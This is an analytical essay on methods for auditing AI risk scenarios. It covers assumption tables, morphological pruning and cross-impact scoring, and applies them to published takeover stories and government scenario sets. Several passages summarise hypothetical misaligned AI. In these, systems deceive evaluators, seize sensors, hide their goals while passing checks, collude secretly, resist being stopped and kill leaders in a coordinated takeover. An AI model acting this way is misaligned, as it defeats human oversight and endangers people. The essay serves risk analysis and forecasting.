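Two of the stories are fast. In "brain in a box", a single system becomes superintelligent in a world much like today's and seizes power. In "Flash Economy", several systems do so within months and divide the world between them. The other five are slow. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, wrote three of them. In the first, systems chase measurable targets such as reported crime, and humans gradually lose influence without any seizure of power. In the second, systems learn to make the world look good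 to their overseers, and eventually seize the cameras and sensors. In the third, systems that want influence for its own sake strike during a crisis. In "Production Web", companies' systems maximise output until they use up what people need to live. In the last story, by Kokotajlo, one project slowly pulls so far ahead that nobody can resist it.

Martin's follow-up, written with Clarke's help, put the same stories into a table with four new columns:

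- the human decisions that have to go wrong
- the strength of the pressure to keep deploying AI despite the danger
- the abilities the systems need in order to take over
- how far engineers can fix misalignment by patching one fault at a time, which Martin called its "hackability"

Reading down the columns shows that fast stories need few assumptions about society, because sudden progress leaves it no time to respond. Slow stories have to assume strong commercial or military pressure to explain why companies and governments keep deploying dangerous systems for years, sometimes after visible accidents. Production Web has to assume the strongest pressure, because its systems are obviously harmful and several years pass without anyone stopping them.

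The abilities column varies in the opposite direction. A system that starts with nothing must be extraordinarily capable to defeat everyone, while one that already runs factories and drones needs much less ability. In the scenario where people gradually lose influence, the system needs none.

The patching column contains the assumption that is easiest to miss. If engineers can fix every fault as it appears, there is no disaster. If they can fix nothing, accidents pile up early and probably scare people into slowing down. The dangerous case is in between, where patches work on weak systems, gain people's trust, and then fail on strong ones. Slow disaster stories mostly depend on this middle case. Martin gives a reason to believe it, although it is also convenient for storytellers. The usual training methods reward systems for results that look good to people, and as systems become more capable,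 these can differ from results that are good.

Martin was less sure how strong the pressure to deploy would be. If AI turns out to be like nuclear weapons, visible danger might make governments cautious. But if it is like fossil fuels, the profits come early and the damage later, so the pressure to deploy outweighs caution. The table shows which scenarios depend on this question but does not resolve it.

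Martin also changed entries in the table to invent stories. In "Automated War", countries hand their armies to AI systems that pursue their operators' goals well, but the systems misjudge one another and commit to ruinous wars. This is another case in which people lose control even though each system seems aligned.

Later work has also compared scenarios, but mostly under different headings. *Threat Model Literature Review*, by a team at Google DeepMind, summarises many accounts of how misaligned AI could lead to catastrophe, including some of the same stories. It sorts them by technical cause and by the path to disaster, with no separate heading for competitive pressure or human decisions. This suited the team's aim of choosing alignment research projects, but it left out the social assumptions, which are the most revealing part of Martin's table. Researchers also still disagree about the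 speed of progress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that people who expect gradual progress also expect warning signs and years in which to adapt governance. Martin's comparison suggests asking why people wasted those years in any gradual story that ends badly.

### Unstated assumptions in academic papers

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, looked for tacit assumptions in the literature on AI and existential risk. In September 2024 they searched the academic databases Scopus and Web of Science and found 233 items. They removed 45 duplicates, then cut the rest to 110 after reading abstracts and to 81 after reading the papers. At least two of the three authors read each paper and used a shared coding sheet to record how it defines AI, how it treats time and probability, and which material and social conditions it mentions.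 The published article doesn't report how often the readers agreed.

Many papers define AI by comparing it with people, and take success in games or on benchmarks as a sign of general ability. A considerable share tie loss of control to consciousness, sentience or a similar mental state, and assume such states will appear as performance improves. Calculated probabilities and dates are very common. One paper, for example, argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. Some authors expect a sudden loss of control.

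Almost none of the papers discuss the chips, money, energy, companies or politics that any advanced AI would depend on. Bareis and colleagues name a few exceptions, including a paper in which Thorstad points to physical limits on computing and to declining research productivity.

They turn their findings into a list of questions for readers. One of these, "Does the referent change from AI to AGI?", would be a useful check on any assumption table, because a premise that is true of present systems may fail for the more general ones that appear later in the same text. Another is whether the author assumes that AI's abilities grow linearly, exponentially or in a way that depends on circumstances.

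The review is good evidence that these papers seldom state their material assumptions, but weaker evidence that the assumptions are false. Authors may leave out chip supply because they take it for granted, and a reader would have to examine chip supply itself to find out whether they were right. Bareis and colleagues accept that such futures can't be proved or disproved, only judged more or less plausible, yet they make the much stronger claim that these futures are "wishful worries" that policymakers need not put first. They also call the silence about society "strategic ignorance" and ask whether authors profit from drawing attention to AI. A financial interest is a reason to check a premise carefully, but it doesn't show that the premise is false.

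Their objection to machine consciousness also applies to fewer scenarios than it seems to. Consciousness does not appear in any of the four columns of Martin's table. A system that plans well and pursues the wrong goal could take over whether or not it feels anything, so the objection does not apply to a scenario that never relies on sentience.

The search was also limited to indexed academic work, which Bareis and colleagues acknowledge excludes part of the field. Most long scenarios appear as reports or websites, and some of these state their material conditions. For example, two of the four baseline assumptions in Take-off concern data centres and government support.

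### A table for Take-off

Take-off begins in mid-2025, when AI companies set their systems to work on AI research. By 2027 an American company, FrontierAI, and a Chinese one, UnboundAI, are well ahead of their domestic rivals. A small team at FrontierAI becomes uneasy because the models behave too perfectly, and suspects them of telling evaluators what they want to hear. The company's lie detectors can't resolve this because they use older models as a baseline, and those models may have done the same. Executives dismiss the concern, and the careers of researchers who raise it suffer.

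In 2028 the companies automate nearly all their research. FrontierAI's system, Pantheon, persuades the chief executive to release it to the public. UnboundAI responds by releasing Sage, and lets anyone download two of its three versions. Terrorists use one of these to plan an attack with an engineered virus, and a lockdown narrowly contains the outbreak. By 2030 people mostly approve whatever the systems propose, and the story splits into separate branches.

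In "The Cognitive Revolution", the systems look after people well. Growth is very fast, most countries pay a basic income, and by 2032 humanity chooses to slow down and reflect. In "Loss of Control", most safety researchers believe they have solved alignment. Then, in early 2032, drones kill dozens of leaders within a day. The systems had been misaligned all along, each in its own way, and after months of secret bargaining they agree to build a joint successor. By 2196 only 220 million people remain, living in comfortable reserves.

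The table below lists the published baseline assumptions alongside other premises the story needs. The second and fourth columns are interpretation, which readers can check against the quotations in the third.

| Baseline assumption | What the story also needs | Passage | Cause given? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems take over their own development | In late 2027, people who suspect deception cannot get the systems withdrawn | "Executives dismiss the concerns." | Yes: progress is fast, and critics face demotion |
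| Investment in data centres pays off | The shortage of computing power that slows research in 2026 stops mattering much | "Yet progress remains bottlenecked." | Partly: bigger data centres and more efficient methods |
| Governments back their AI champions | Cognitive Revolution: governments can still overrule systems that run whole organisations | "governments retain a degree of control" | No: the systems themselves keep order |
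| The race overrides safety, and work on alignment waits | Cognitive Revolution: the main systems turn out to be mostly benign | "AI systems still act in line with human welfare" | No |
| The same | Loss of Control: the systems pass every check while pursuing other goals | "Most of the world's advanced AI systems were never truly aligned." | Yes: the story prepares for it in 2026 and 2027 |
| None | Cognitive Revolution: rogue systems that want more computing power cannot prevent the slowdown | "progress slows—not from failure, but from choice" | No |

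The darker ending fits the shared part of the story much better. In that part, companies postpone alignment work, training rewards flattery, and a team suspects the systems of deception. The suspicion proves correct in the darker ending, but in the happier one the systems turn out to be mostly benign, without explanation.

This is a gap in the happier ending rather than a contradiction. Postponing research makes alignment less likely without ruling it out, and in 2027 the narrator says only that the models might be deceiving people. It is also coherent for AI to be both powerful and benign. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives separate probabilities for AI taking over and for its goals then being misaligned with human flourishing. It also includes a path on which the goals start out aligned and drift later. The Cognitive Revolution may hint at such drift, since many of its systems have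 developed a passion for mathematics that sometimes takes resources away from people.

The gap matters because a policymaker who reads the two endings will want to know what would bring about the better one, and the text offers nothing to act on. The Centre for Future Generations lists "scalable alignment" among the factors behind its scenarios. The term means that somebody knows how to make systems share their developers' goals even when people can no longer judge the systems' work. The Cognitive Revolution never mentions anyone discovering such a method.

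In Loss of Control, superintelligent systems need just six weeks to learn how to align their successor. Özcan and colleagues could add a similar discovery to the happier ending, with Pantheon doing the work on people's behalf. But Pantheon would have to be willing to help, so this fix would still need some earlier cause for its good behaviour.

The table can also include figures from outside the story. One baseline assumption is that the computing power used for training grows more than fivefold a year. The Centre's methodology uses a factor of 3.5 for Take-off, slowing over time. Even without that slowdown, growth from its figure for the largest training run of 2024 would reach about 7 × 10²⁸ operations in 2028, but in the story the leading models pass 10²⁹ that summer. The two figures may count different things, because the story's total includes later rounds of training. The discrepancy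 still deserves a row because the speed of progress determines how long people have to react.

According to another entry in the methodology, computing power in Loss of Control grows faster than the trend in 2031 and 2032 because AI systems are trying to consolidate power. The open attack in the story comes only in early 2032, so during 2031 people must have approved or failed to notice a building boom that served the AI systems. This fits people's habit of accepting recommendations, but the story doesn't mention it.

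### Implied premises depend on the reader

Careful readers can infer opposite premises from the same story, and so can one reader at different times. In their first comparison, Clarke and Martin thought that Christiano's story about the seized sensors probably needed stronger competitive pressure, or faster progress, than the one in which influence drains away, because it contains more accidents and something has to explain why people carry on regardless. Martin's follow-up rates the pressure in the same story lower, because people there work together to patch each fault. Both inferences are reasonable, but the second has somewhat better support, since the follow-up cites Christiano's comment that society in this story handles AI more competently than he expects. Clarke and Martin warned that they were interpreting other people's scenarios and asked for corrections.

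Quoting the passage behind each entry settles some of these disputes. The first comparison attributes the story of influence-seeking systems to Christiano, with further work by Joe Carlsmith, and describes it as involving many AI systems. Someone filling in a table might then record that Carlsmith's argument requires many systems. But in Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the danger is that nearly all humans lose power, "whether at the hands of one AI system, or many". Including those words in the passage column would help prevent the mistake and make it easy to correct.

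When a scenario depends on a premise it never states, the auditor quotes the event that relies on the premise and writes the inference in a separate column. For the happier ending of Take-off, the auditor quotes the sentence about AI systems acting in line with human welfare and infers that something must have made them do so. A reader who expects capable AI to be benign by default will reject the inference and see no gap. The reader and the auditor disagree about a background rule, and the separate columns let them argue about it without first arguing about what the scenario says.

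## Testing assumptions in pairs

An assumption table is drawn from a finished story, while morphological analysis begins before the story is written. An analyst lists the factors that matter, gives each a few possible values, and strikes out the combinations of values that cannot go together. Each remaining combination is an outline for a possible scenario. The astrophysicist Fritz Zwicky developed the method in the 1940s, partly to look for new kinds of jet engine, and both GO-Science and the Centre for Future Generations used it to build their AI scenarios.

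Analysts usually work through the values in pairs, because striking out one pair removes every combination that contains it. If each factor has two possible values, that is a quarter of all combinations. Ritchey (2022), in *General Morphological Analysis*, puts the typical reduction at 90% or even 99%, and distinguishes three reasons for striking out a pair:

- The two values contradict each other, as "nobody can switch the system off" and "regulators switch it off" do.
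- The pair is possible but very unlikely, such as a treaty without inspections that every country obeys.
- The analysts exclude the pair because of a value judgement, which Ritchey says they should do with care and label clearly.

Only the first reason makes a combination inconsistent in the sense used so far, so a reader who finds a combination missing from a set needs to know why somebody removed it.

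### From 32 combinations to five scenarios

GO-Science built the first version of its scenarios in 2023, with help from more than 70 experts. According to GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), the team began with 27 uncertainties and grouped them into five factors (capability, access, safety, use and geopolitics). It described two extreme outcomes for each factor, which gives 32 combinations. It then tested each outcome against every outcome of the other factors, 40 pairs in all, and eliminated combinations that seemed particularly implausible or incoherent. Thirteen remained, and experts voted to help choose five that were diverse and interesting.

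A few judgements are enough to rule out this many combinations. If five factors, A to E, can each be high or low, there are 32 combinations. Ruling out high A with high B, high B with high C, high C with high D, and high D with high E leaves exactly 13. The methodology chapter doesn't list the pairs that GO-Science ruled out or the 13 combinations it kept, so readers cannot check the judgements that shaped the set. A future missing from the set may still be possible. GO-Science deliberately left out any largely benign scenario because it wanted every scenario to give policymakers a problem to solve.

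How the uncertainties are grouped matters as much as which ones are pruned. The safety factor combines five of the original 27 uncertainties, including whether people can control AI systems, whether the systems are aligned, and whether anyone can interpret how they work. In its two outcomes, "more safe" and "less safe", all five get better or worse together. Pair tests only compare one factor with another, so they cannot check whether an assumption about control is consistent with one about alignment.

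GO-Science calls its two-way split "unrealistically binary" and says it needed the simplification to reach a manageable number of scenarios. Even 27 yes-or-no factors would produce about 134 million combinations, which is too many to review. But they would produce only 1,404 pairs of values, which a large group of experts could work through. The team could have tested the pairs first and grouped the factors afterwards.

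When the Government Office for Science revised the set in 2026, it made one such split. After comments from peer reviewers, it separated labour displacement from adoption to avoid confusing how widely people use AI with what AI does to their jobs. The team could then consider wide use with modest job losses, and one of the new scenarios, Augmented Growth, comes close to that combination. The office did not split the safety factor, which became the Security scale discussed earlier.

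### Nine yes-or-no questions

CFG narrowed an initial list of 25 factors to nine, and treated each as something that either happens or does not:

- AI agents become economically useful.
- AI can speed up AI research at least threefold ("automated research").
- Guardrails prevent large-scale misuse of closed models and biological design tools.
- Somebody knows a method for scalable alignment.
- The United States has only a narrow lead over China.
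- One developer is a clear front-runner, at least a year ahead of its competitors.
- Anyone can download a powerful model ("open-weight models").
- The American and Chinese governments both launch big projects to win an AI race.
- At least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the EU and China, sign a binding safety agreement.

None of the nine asks whether people can still switch a system off, so this set cannot reveal a conflict about that either.

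Nine yes-or-no factors give 2⁹ = 512 combinations. The CFG team then looked at pairs and triplets of values, and published four exclusion rules:

| Combination excluded | Reason given |
|---|---|
| No automated research, and scalable alignment unsolved | Alignment matters less if AI does not become highly capable |
| No automated research, and an escalating US-China race | Governments would probably not treat AI as urgent enough |
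| A clear front-runner and a narrow US lead, without a safety agreement | The two leads cannot both be real |
| Powerful open-weight models, and inadequate guardrails | Cases of misuse are more relevant to policy |

Anyone can work out how many combinations these rules leave. The first two both involve automated research, so they have to be taken together. Research, alignment and the race can combine in eight ways. If research is automated, all four combinations of the other two factors survive. If it is not, only one does, with alignment solved and no race. That leaves 5/8. The third rule removes one of the eight combinations of its three factors and leaves 7/8, and the fourth removes one of four and leaves 3/4. No rule mentions useful agents. Since these groups of factors do not overlap, the fractions multiply:

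512 × 5/8 × 7/8 × 3/4 = 210

So 41% of the combinations survive, almost the same share as GO-Science's 13 out of 32, and far more than Ritchey's typical figure. Most of the narrowing came later, when the team used judgement to group the survivors into ten narratives. For one of these, about American and Chinese competition, it specified automated research, a narrow American lead and no treaty. Of the 210 combinations, 24 meet these three conditions, and alignment is solved in half of them. The team gave a variation in other factors, including alignment, its own scenario only if it would change what the narrative meant for decision-makers. This is a sensible way to keep a report short, but it means that a reader cannot infer from the three conditions whether the narrative's AI systems are under control.

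### Mistakes in the rules

The exclusion rules are background rules, and an auditor can check them like any others.

Taken literally, the first rule excludes the most ordinary kind of plateau, in which progress stalls and nobody solves alignment. Of the 210 remaining worlds, 42 have no automated research, and in all 42 somebody has found a method for aligning systems too capable for people to supervise. Alignment may matter less if AI never becomes very capable, but that is a reason to ignore the alignment factor in those worlds, rather than delete the ones in which alignment is unsolved.

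The second rule is a doubtful claim about how governments behave. States have raced to build weapons that did not yet exist. The United States began work on an atomic bomb years before anyone had built one, largely for fear that Germany would build one first. American and Chinese leaders could likewise spend heavily on AI because they expect it to automate research, even before it does.

The third rule depends on what "narrow" means, and CFG defines it in two conflicting ways. Its table of factors defines a narrow lead as less than a year, but its explanation of the rule describes the same factor as the United States being ahead of China "for at least 1 year". The table is almost certainly right, because its definition makes sense of the rule. If an American company is at least a year ahead of everyone, its lead over China cannot be less than a year. Under the other definition, the same company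 would satisfy both conditions, and the rule would have nothing to exclude. The rule has an exception for an agreement because an international consortium could then be the front-runner, with American and Chinese developers close together behind it.

Even with the right definition, the rule removes worlds it should keep. If a Chinese company is two years ahead of everyone else, there is a clear front-runner, and the leading American developer counts as less than a year ahead of China because it is behind. Without a safety agreement, the rule removes this world. A clearer name for the factor, or a third value for a Chinese lead, would have prevented this.

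The fourth rule's explanation seems to contradict the pair it lists. The team says it left out powerful open-weight models without large-scale misuse, to concentrate on cases where people misuse them. But the listed pair is open-weight models with insufficient guardrails, which is where misuse is most likely. The other three rules list the combination to be removed. This one may list the combination to be kept, or somebody may have typed 0 instead of 1. The published stories suggest that the team kept the misuse cases as it intended, since terrorists in Take-off use a downloadable model to plan their attack. The guardrails factor also covers closed models and biological design tools, so neither of its values settles whether anyone misuses an open-weight model.

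Neither mistake changes the total of 210. Correcting the fourth rule would replace 70 of the surviving combinations with 70 others, so someone who checked only the arithmetic would miss the mistake. To find such mistakes, an auditor has to compare each rule with the definitions and check which worlds it removes. Ritchey (2015), in *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling*, counts this among the benefits of pair testing, which he describes as a way to check that the concepts are clear as well as to remove incompatible values.

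The tests also covered outlines, not finished stories. CFG says that its scenarios changed from the initial narratives as experts commented and events overtook the drafts. For example, the team had assumed that an arms race would lead to acute conflict. Reviewers suggested that it might settle into a long standoff, and the team then wrote both endings. Each such change can reintroduce a combination already ruled out, so the pairs need testing again at the end.

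A second round would still have missed the gap in Take-off's happier ending. The alignment factor records only whether anyone knows a reliable method, and people don't find one in either ending, so both endings get the same value.

### Scoring influences

A pair test checks only whether two values can exist together. Ritchey points out that it takes no account of direction or cause. It therefore can't distinguish the claim that a race makes alignment harder to solve from the claim that solved alignment makes a race more attractive. Grading pairs is a partial remedy. *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (2024), a study of possible long-term futures for civilisation, rates each pair from 0 for no consistency to 3 for high consistency. Grades separate awkward combinations from impossible ones, but they still don't show direction.

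Cross-impact balances, a method that Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle of the University of Stuttgart developed in 2001, add direction. Experts judge how strongly each state of one factor promotes or hinders each state of another, usually on a scale from −3 to +3. The influence of A on B and the influence of B on A get separate scores. For any combination of states, the analyst then adds up the scores that bear on each state. Weimer-Jehle (2009), in *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis*, calls this sum the impact score:

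θⱼₗ = Σᵢ Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, l)

Here zᵢ is the state that factor i has in the scenario, and Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, l) is the score for how strongly that state pushes factor j towards its state l. The sum runs over all the other factors. A scenario is consistent if, for every factor, no other state has a higher impact score than the one the scenario assumes.

This invented example has three factors. Developers either race or slow down, alignment is solved or unsolved, and human review of AI systems is close or nominal. The scores below show how strongly each state on the left promotes the state at the top of the column. Replacing the state at the top with its opposite always reverses the sign of the score, so a race scores −2 towards solved alignment and +2 towards unsolved alignment.

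| Influence of | on alignment solved | on close review | on a race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowdown | +2 | +2 | |
| Race | −2 | −2 | |
| Alignment solved | | −1 | +1 |
| Alignment unsolved | | +1 | −1 |
| Close review | +1 | | −2 |
| Nominal review | −1 | | +2 |

Each number represents a claim about the world. For instance, solved alignment gets −1 towards close review because people who trust their systems check them less carefully, and close review gets −2 towards a race because review slows developers down.

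Suppose developers slow down, alignment is solved and there is close review. Solved alignment gets +2 from the slowdown and +1 from close review, for a total of +3. Close review gets +2 from the slowdown and −1 from solved alignment, for a total of +1. A race gets +1 from solved alignment and −2 from close review, for a total of −1, so its opposite, the slowdown, gets +1. The scenario is consistent because every assumed state scores higher than its opposite.

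The next table does the same for all eight combinations. Each number is the impact score of the state the scenario assumes. A negative number means the opposite state has more support.

| Scenario | Pace | Alignment | Review | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowdown, solved, close | +1 | +3 | +1 | Yes |
| Slowdown, solved, nominal | −3 | +1 | −1 | No |
| Slowdown, unsolved, close | +3 | −3 | +3 | No |
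| Slowdown, unsolved, nominal | −1 | −1 | −3 | No |
| Race, solved, close | −1 | −1 | −3 | No |
| Race, solved, nominal | +3 | −3 | +3 | No |
| Race, unsolved, close | −3 | +1 | −1 | No |
| Race, unsolved, nominal | +1 | +3 | +1 | Yes |

Two futures are consistent, a careful one that goes well and a reckless one that goes badly. This contrast is partly an artefact of the scoring. Weimer-Jehle proved that if opposite states always get opposite scores, switching every state in a consistent scenario to its opposite produces another consistent scenario. An analyst who scores a table this way and finds an entirely good future will therefore also find an entirely bad one, whatever the subject.

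The method is also much stricter than the test for contradictions. A slowdown with close review and unsolved alignment fails, yet it is easy to imagine, since alignment might be very hard or the slowdown might have begun last month. The −3 means only that, according to these scores, the other two factors push strongly towards solving alignment. An auditor should report that such a scenario runs against the scored pressures and needs an explanation, not that it is impossible.

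The extra strictness is useful because indirect effects are hard to see by eye. Weimer-Jehle's example concerns five acquaintances, who can each agree with a statement, disagree or be indifferent. Their opinions can combine in 243 ways, but only two of these combinations are consistent with how the acquaintances influence one another. In both, Tom and Ray hold the same opinion, although neither directly influences the other.

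### One changed score

Many such scores rest on disputed claims. The −2 for the effect of a race on solved alignment is based on the common view that companies in a race skimp on safety research. But a race also produces more capable AI sooner, and that AI might do the safety research itself. Someone who expects this could change the score to +2.

In a race with nominal review, solved alignment gets +2 from the race and −1 from nominal review, for a total of +1, so it beats unsolved alignment. The other two factors already had scores of +3 in that scenario. A single judgement has therefore made "solved in a race under nominal review" consistent and "unsolved in a race under nominal review" inconsistent. The slowdown scenario stays as it was.

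A smaller change is enough. At exactly +1 the two outcomes tie, and both are consistent. The race leaves alignment unsolved if the score is below +1 and solves it if the score is above. The result depends on whether a race helps alignment more than nominal review harms it. Weimer-Jehle proved more generally that multiplying every score towards one factor by the same positive number never changes the result. The method therefore narrows the dispute over whether racing is dangerous to one about the relative strength of two influences. It cannot settle that dispute, because its result depends on the judgements that people put in.

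For the same reason, averaging can mislead. Suppose half the experts on a panel choose −2 and the other half +2. The average is 0, which gives the same two consistent scenarios as −2, even though it looks neutral. The published result would match the view of the half that chose −2, and readers couldn't tell from the matrix that the other half had disagreed. Ross and Ross (2026), in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, observe that majorities or dominant individuals can determine a panel's consensus, and that panels rarely document dissent.

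Ross and Ross, who study Germany's energy transition using experts simulated by a language model, attach a confidence code from 1 to 5 to every score. They then draw many random versions of the matrix, with a standard deviation that ranges from 0.2 for scores with the highest confidence to 1.5 for those with the lowest. They also add random shocks to the matrix, and report how often a scenario remains consistent. If the average of 0 in the example had the lowest confidence, and the draws followed a bell curve, about a quarter of them would exceed +1, enough for the race to lead to solved alignment. This method is better than a single verdict, but it still misdescribes a divided panel, because neither half believes that the true score is near 0. The panel would do better to run the matrix once for each camp and publish both results.

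Scoring is also laborious. Ross and Ross use 15 factors with three states each, which requires 1,890 scores. Few readers will check them all, so analysts should say which scores would change the outcome if altered.

### Conflicts among three assumptions

Values that are compatible in every pair may still conflict when all of them hold. Suppose that a scenario contains these three premises:

- No test can establish whether an AI system is aligned.
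- The law bans the use of any system that has not passed such a test, and everyone obeys it.
- Hospitals and banks use advanced AI systems widely.

Suppose a scenario assumes that no good tests for advanced AI exist, that a law prevents anyone from using advanced AI that has not passed such tests, and that people use advanced AI. The first two assumptions are consistent if nobody uses advanced AI, the first and third if there is no such law, and the second and third if good tests exist. All three together are impossible, but testing them in pairs would not reveal this.

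The obvious remedy is to test triplets as well, as CFG did. Its rule about front-runners needs three factors because two of them conflict only when there is no safety agreement. But the work grows quickly, since nine yes-or-no factors have 144 pairs of values and 672 triplets. Some conflicts also involve four or more premises.

Cross-impact balances add up influences from several factors, but each score describes one factor's effect on another. Weimer-Jehle showed that helper factors can overcome this limit. In the example, an analyst could add a factor that records whether there is any legal way to use advanced AI. The testing and legal factors together determine its state, and it directly influences whether hospitals and banks use the systems. He proved that, with enough helper factors, the method can represent any problem with a finite number of states. However, an analyst will only add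 this helper after noticing that the three premises might conflict. An assumption table is more likely to reveal the possible conflict, because its last column lists what would have to be true for each claim to hold.

### Change over time

Both methods describe a fixed state of the world, while a scenario describes a sequence of events. A combination that could not last may still be plausible as a temporary stage, and later events can depend on which factor changes first.

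With its original scores, the invented matrix shows that the order of changes can determine where the world settles, or whether it settles at all. Suppose that developers have slowed down and solved alignment, but review has become nominal. The pace of development and the strength of review are now both under pressure to change. If review tightens first, the world settles into the careful future with alignment solved. If the race restarts first, it undermines alignment, and the world settles into the reckless future. If both change at once, all three factors begin to flip back and forth and never settle. The list of consistent scenarios is the same in each case, so it doesn't show the effect of order.

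Weimer-Jehle describes four rules for updating a scenario step by step, such as changing every badly supported state at once or only the worst one. Zhao (2023), in *An approach to extend Cross-Impact Balance method in multiple timespans*, compares these rules to styles of policy, from radical reform to fixing one problem at a time. Zhao also reviews ways to add dates. In one, experts draw up a new matrix whenever a factor crosses a threshold. In Zhao's own version, experts prepare a matrix for every period in advance, and the analyst links the scenarios reached from the most starting points in each period.

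A chain of scenarios can be consistent within each period and still contain an enormous unexplained change from one period to the next, which is the fault an audit looks for. Zhao warns that in a symmetrical matrix, extremely good and extremely bad scenarios carry equal weight, so the chain may jump from one to the other between neighbouring periods. Zhao suggests adding weights or asking experts to vote, which would make the chain smoother but would not explain its changes. Ross and Ross also link periods, at five-year intervals from 2025 to 2050, and caution that consistent impact scores do not guarantee a coherent narrative.

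*Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, October 2026) describes a program that checks the events in a scenario. It treats a scenario as a plan, meaning a series of actions that leads from the present to some future. The analyst specifies who can do what, under which conditions and with what effects, what each actor wants, and which rules must hold at every moment. The program searches all sequences up to a chosen length and discards any that break a rule or in which an actor does something that serves none of its aims.

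Polyscene uses the 1973 oil crisis as its running example. A cartel can impose an embargo only if its members are united, and a united cartel can split. Each event is possible when it happens, so checking each step separately would accept a story in which the cartel imposes an embargo and then splits while the embargo continues. Polyscene rejects this story because a rule requires the cartel to be united while an embargo is in force. An AI scenario could break a similar rule if a treaty that depends on inspections stayed in force after the inspections stopped working.

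Polyscene also chooses a diverse set of scenarios. The analyst names the factors whose final values distinguish futures, and the program returns one story for each distinct outcome it can reach. GO-Science's experts also wanted diversity, but they had to judge it by voting. Polyscene doesn't rank stories by likelihood, so it doesn't favour familiar futures, and it leaves out the outcome the organisation already expects.

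The researchers tested the program on possible wars among six countries, starting from the situation on 1 January 2021. Six countries form 15 pairs, which gives 32,768 combinations of war and peace. With at most five events per story, the program returned eight outcomes, involving wars between five pairs. Three of those pairs had fought by the start of 2026: Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Iran and the United States. None of the ten pairs missing from the outcomes had. The match is less impressive because the researchers chose the countries and wrote the rules after these wars had begun, and they present the comparison as an illustration. The stories can also be odd. In the one that ends with war between Russia and Ukraine, Ukraine first appeals to Iran for support against Russia, although Iran supplied Russia with drones in the real war.

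The program can find only what its model includes. It missed the factory stoppages that followed the attacks on Red Sea shipping, because reaching them would have taken more than five events. It could not send cargo across Panama by rail during the drought there, because its model did not include the railway. Its rules about incompatible values also still apply only to pairs, which Abdelwahed and colleagues call a limit of the current implementation.

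For scenarios about control, the choice of distinguishing factors would matter most. Polyscene treats two stories as the same if those factors end with the same values, even if the events leading there differ. If the only factor were whether people are in charge in 2040, Polyscene would treat a story in which people shut down a misaligned system just in time the same as one in which they never built it, and would return only one of them.

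## Comparing assumptions across scenarios

Two scenarios can each be free of contradictions and still conflict with each other. Suppose an accident makes governments cautious in one story, and a similar accident changes nothing in another story by the same authors. An official who reads both will not know what to expect after an accident. A cross-scenario check tests whether several scenarios or branches apply the same background rules or explain any differences.

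The auditor begins with each scenario's assumption table. For every event that bears on control, the auditor writes down the general claim that makes the event believable, such as "people stop checking AI systems once the systems are cheap enough". The auditor then compares the scenarios' claims on each subject and, where they differ, looks in the text for a cause of the difference. The cause must be able to produce that difference, and it must be absent from one of the scenarios or much weaker there, because something common to both cannot explain why they differ.

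The meaning of an unexplained difference between scenarios depends on who wrote them. Scenarios in a single set branch from the same present, and readers will assume that the same causes work the same way in all of them, so the authors should explain any exceptions. Separate teams don't have to agree on how causes work. If their rules differ, the auditor identifies the disagreement and works out what each team would have to believe.

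### Four properties in one Security score

The set that the Government Office for Science published in June 2026 suits this method because it includes scores for every scenario.

| Scenario | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
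| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

A high distribution score means many companies and countries compete at the frontier, and powerful models are cheap and easy to get. The scores are relative, so even a capability score of 1 means systems well beyond those of 2026.

In an annex, GO-Science also states some of its background assumptions about how the factors affect one another. Security tends to fall as capability rises, because safety measures lag behind. It also tends to fall as open-weight models spread, because users can remove the safeguards. It rises with global cooperation, because no country can guarantee it alone.

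Anyone can check these rules against the scores. Five scenarios form ten pairs, and the cooperation scores differ in nine of them. In seven of those nine, the more cooperative world is also more secure, as the rule implies. Both exceptions involve Transformation Economy. GO-Science also expects people to supervise insecure systems more closely and give them less autonomy, so that the systems displace fewer workers. But in seven of the nine pairs with different Security scores, the less secure world has more displacement. Withholding autonomy from unsafe systems would limit the danger, but in most of these worlds something overrides that caution. The exceptions to the rules show an auditor where to look for a cause. They are not errors, because the rules describe tendencies and several factors act at once.

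The Security score combines the properties listed in the annex: alignment, control, interpretability and malicious use. Some of these also appear separately in an earlier UK government paper, in a warning about AI that is "misaligned, misused or inadequately controlled". The 2026 set does not score them separately, but its narratives include some information about nearly all of them. The entries below are interpretations of those narratives.

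| Scenario and Security score | Do systems act as intended? | Can people stop them? | Can people check their reasoning? | Malicious use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn, 4 | Mostly, with surprises | No escapes mentioned | Not mentioned | Common, but defences keep pace |
| Open Frontier, 2 | Improving, with serious exceptions | Not always | Open models allow closer scrutiny | Widespread and ahead of defences |
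| Augmented Growth, 5 | Generally | No escapes mentioned | Somewhat | Defences stop most large-scale threats |
| Transformation Economy, 4 | Generally | Yes, but they overrule AI less and less | To some extent | Serious incidents persist |
| Take-Off, 1 | No, the leading system hides its own goals | Doubtful, since it resists and runs critical systems | No | Mostly a danger still to come |

Slow Burn and Transformation Economy have the same score for different reasons. People in Slow Burn give AI little autonomy, which limits the damage from its mistakes, while people in Transformation Economy give it a great deal, and the systems are mostly trustworthy. Take-Off has the lowest score, which by definition includes severe and widespread malicious use. Yet its leading systems resist jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's safeguards), and terrorist use is a risk that has not materialised.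 Criminals do more harm in Open Frontier, which scores higher. A policy against criminal misuse that looks good in Take-Off has therefore passed an easier test than readers would expect from the scores.

### Rogue systems at the lowest capability score

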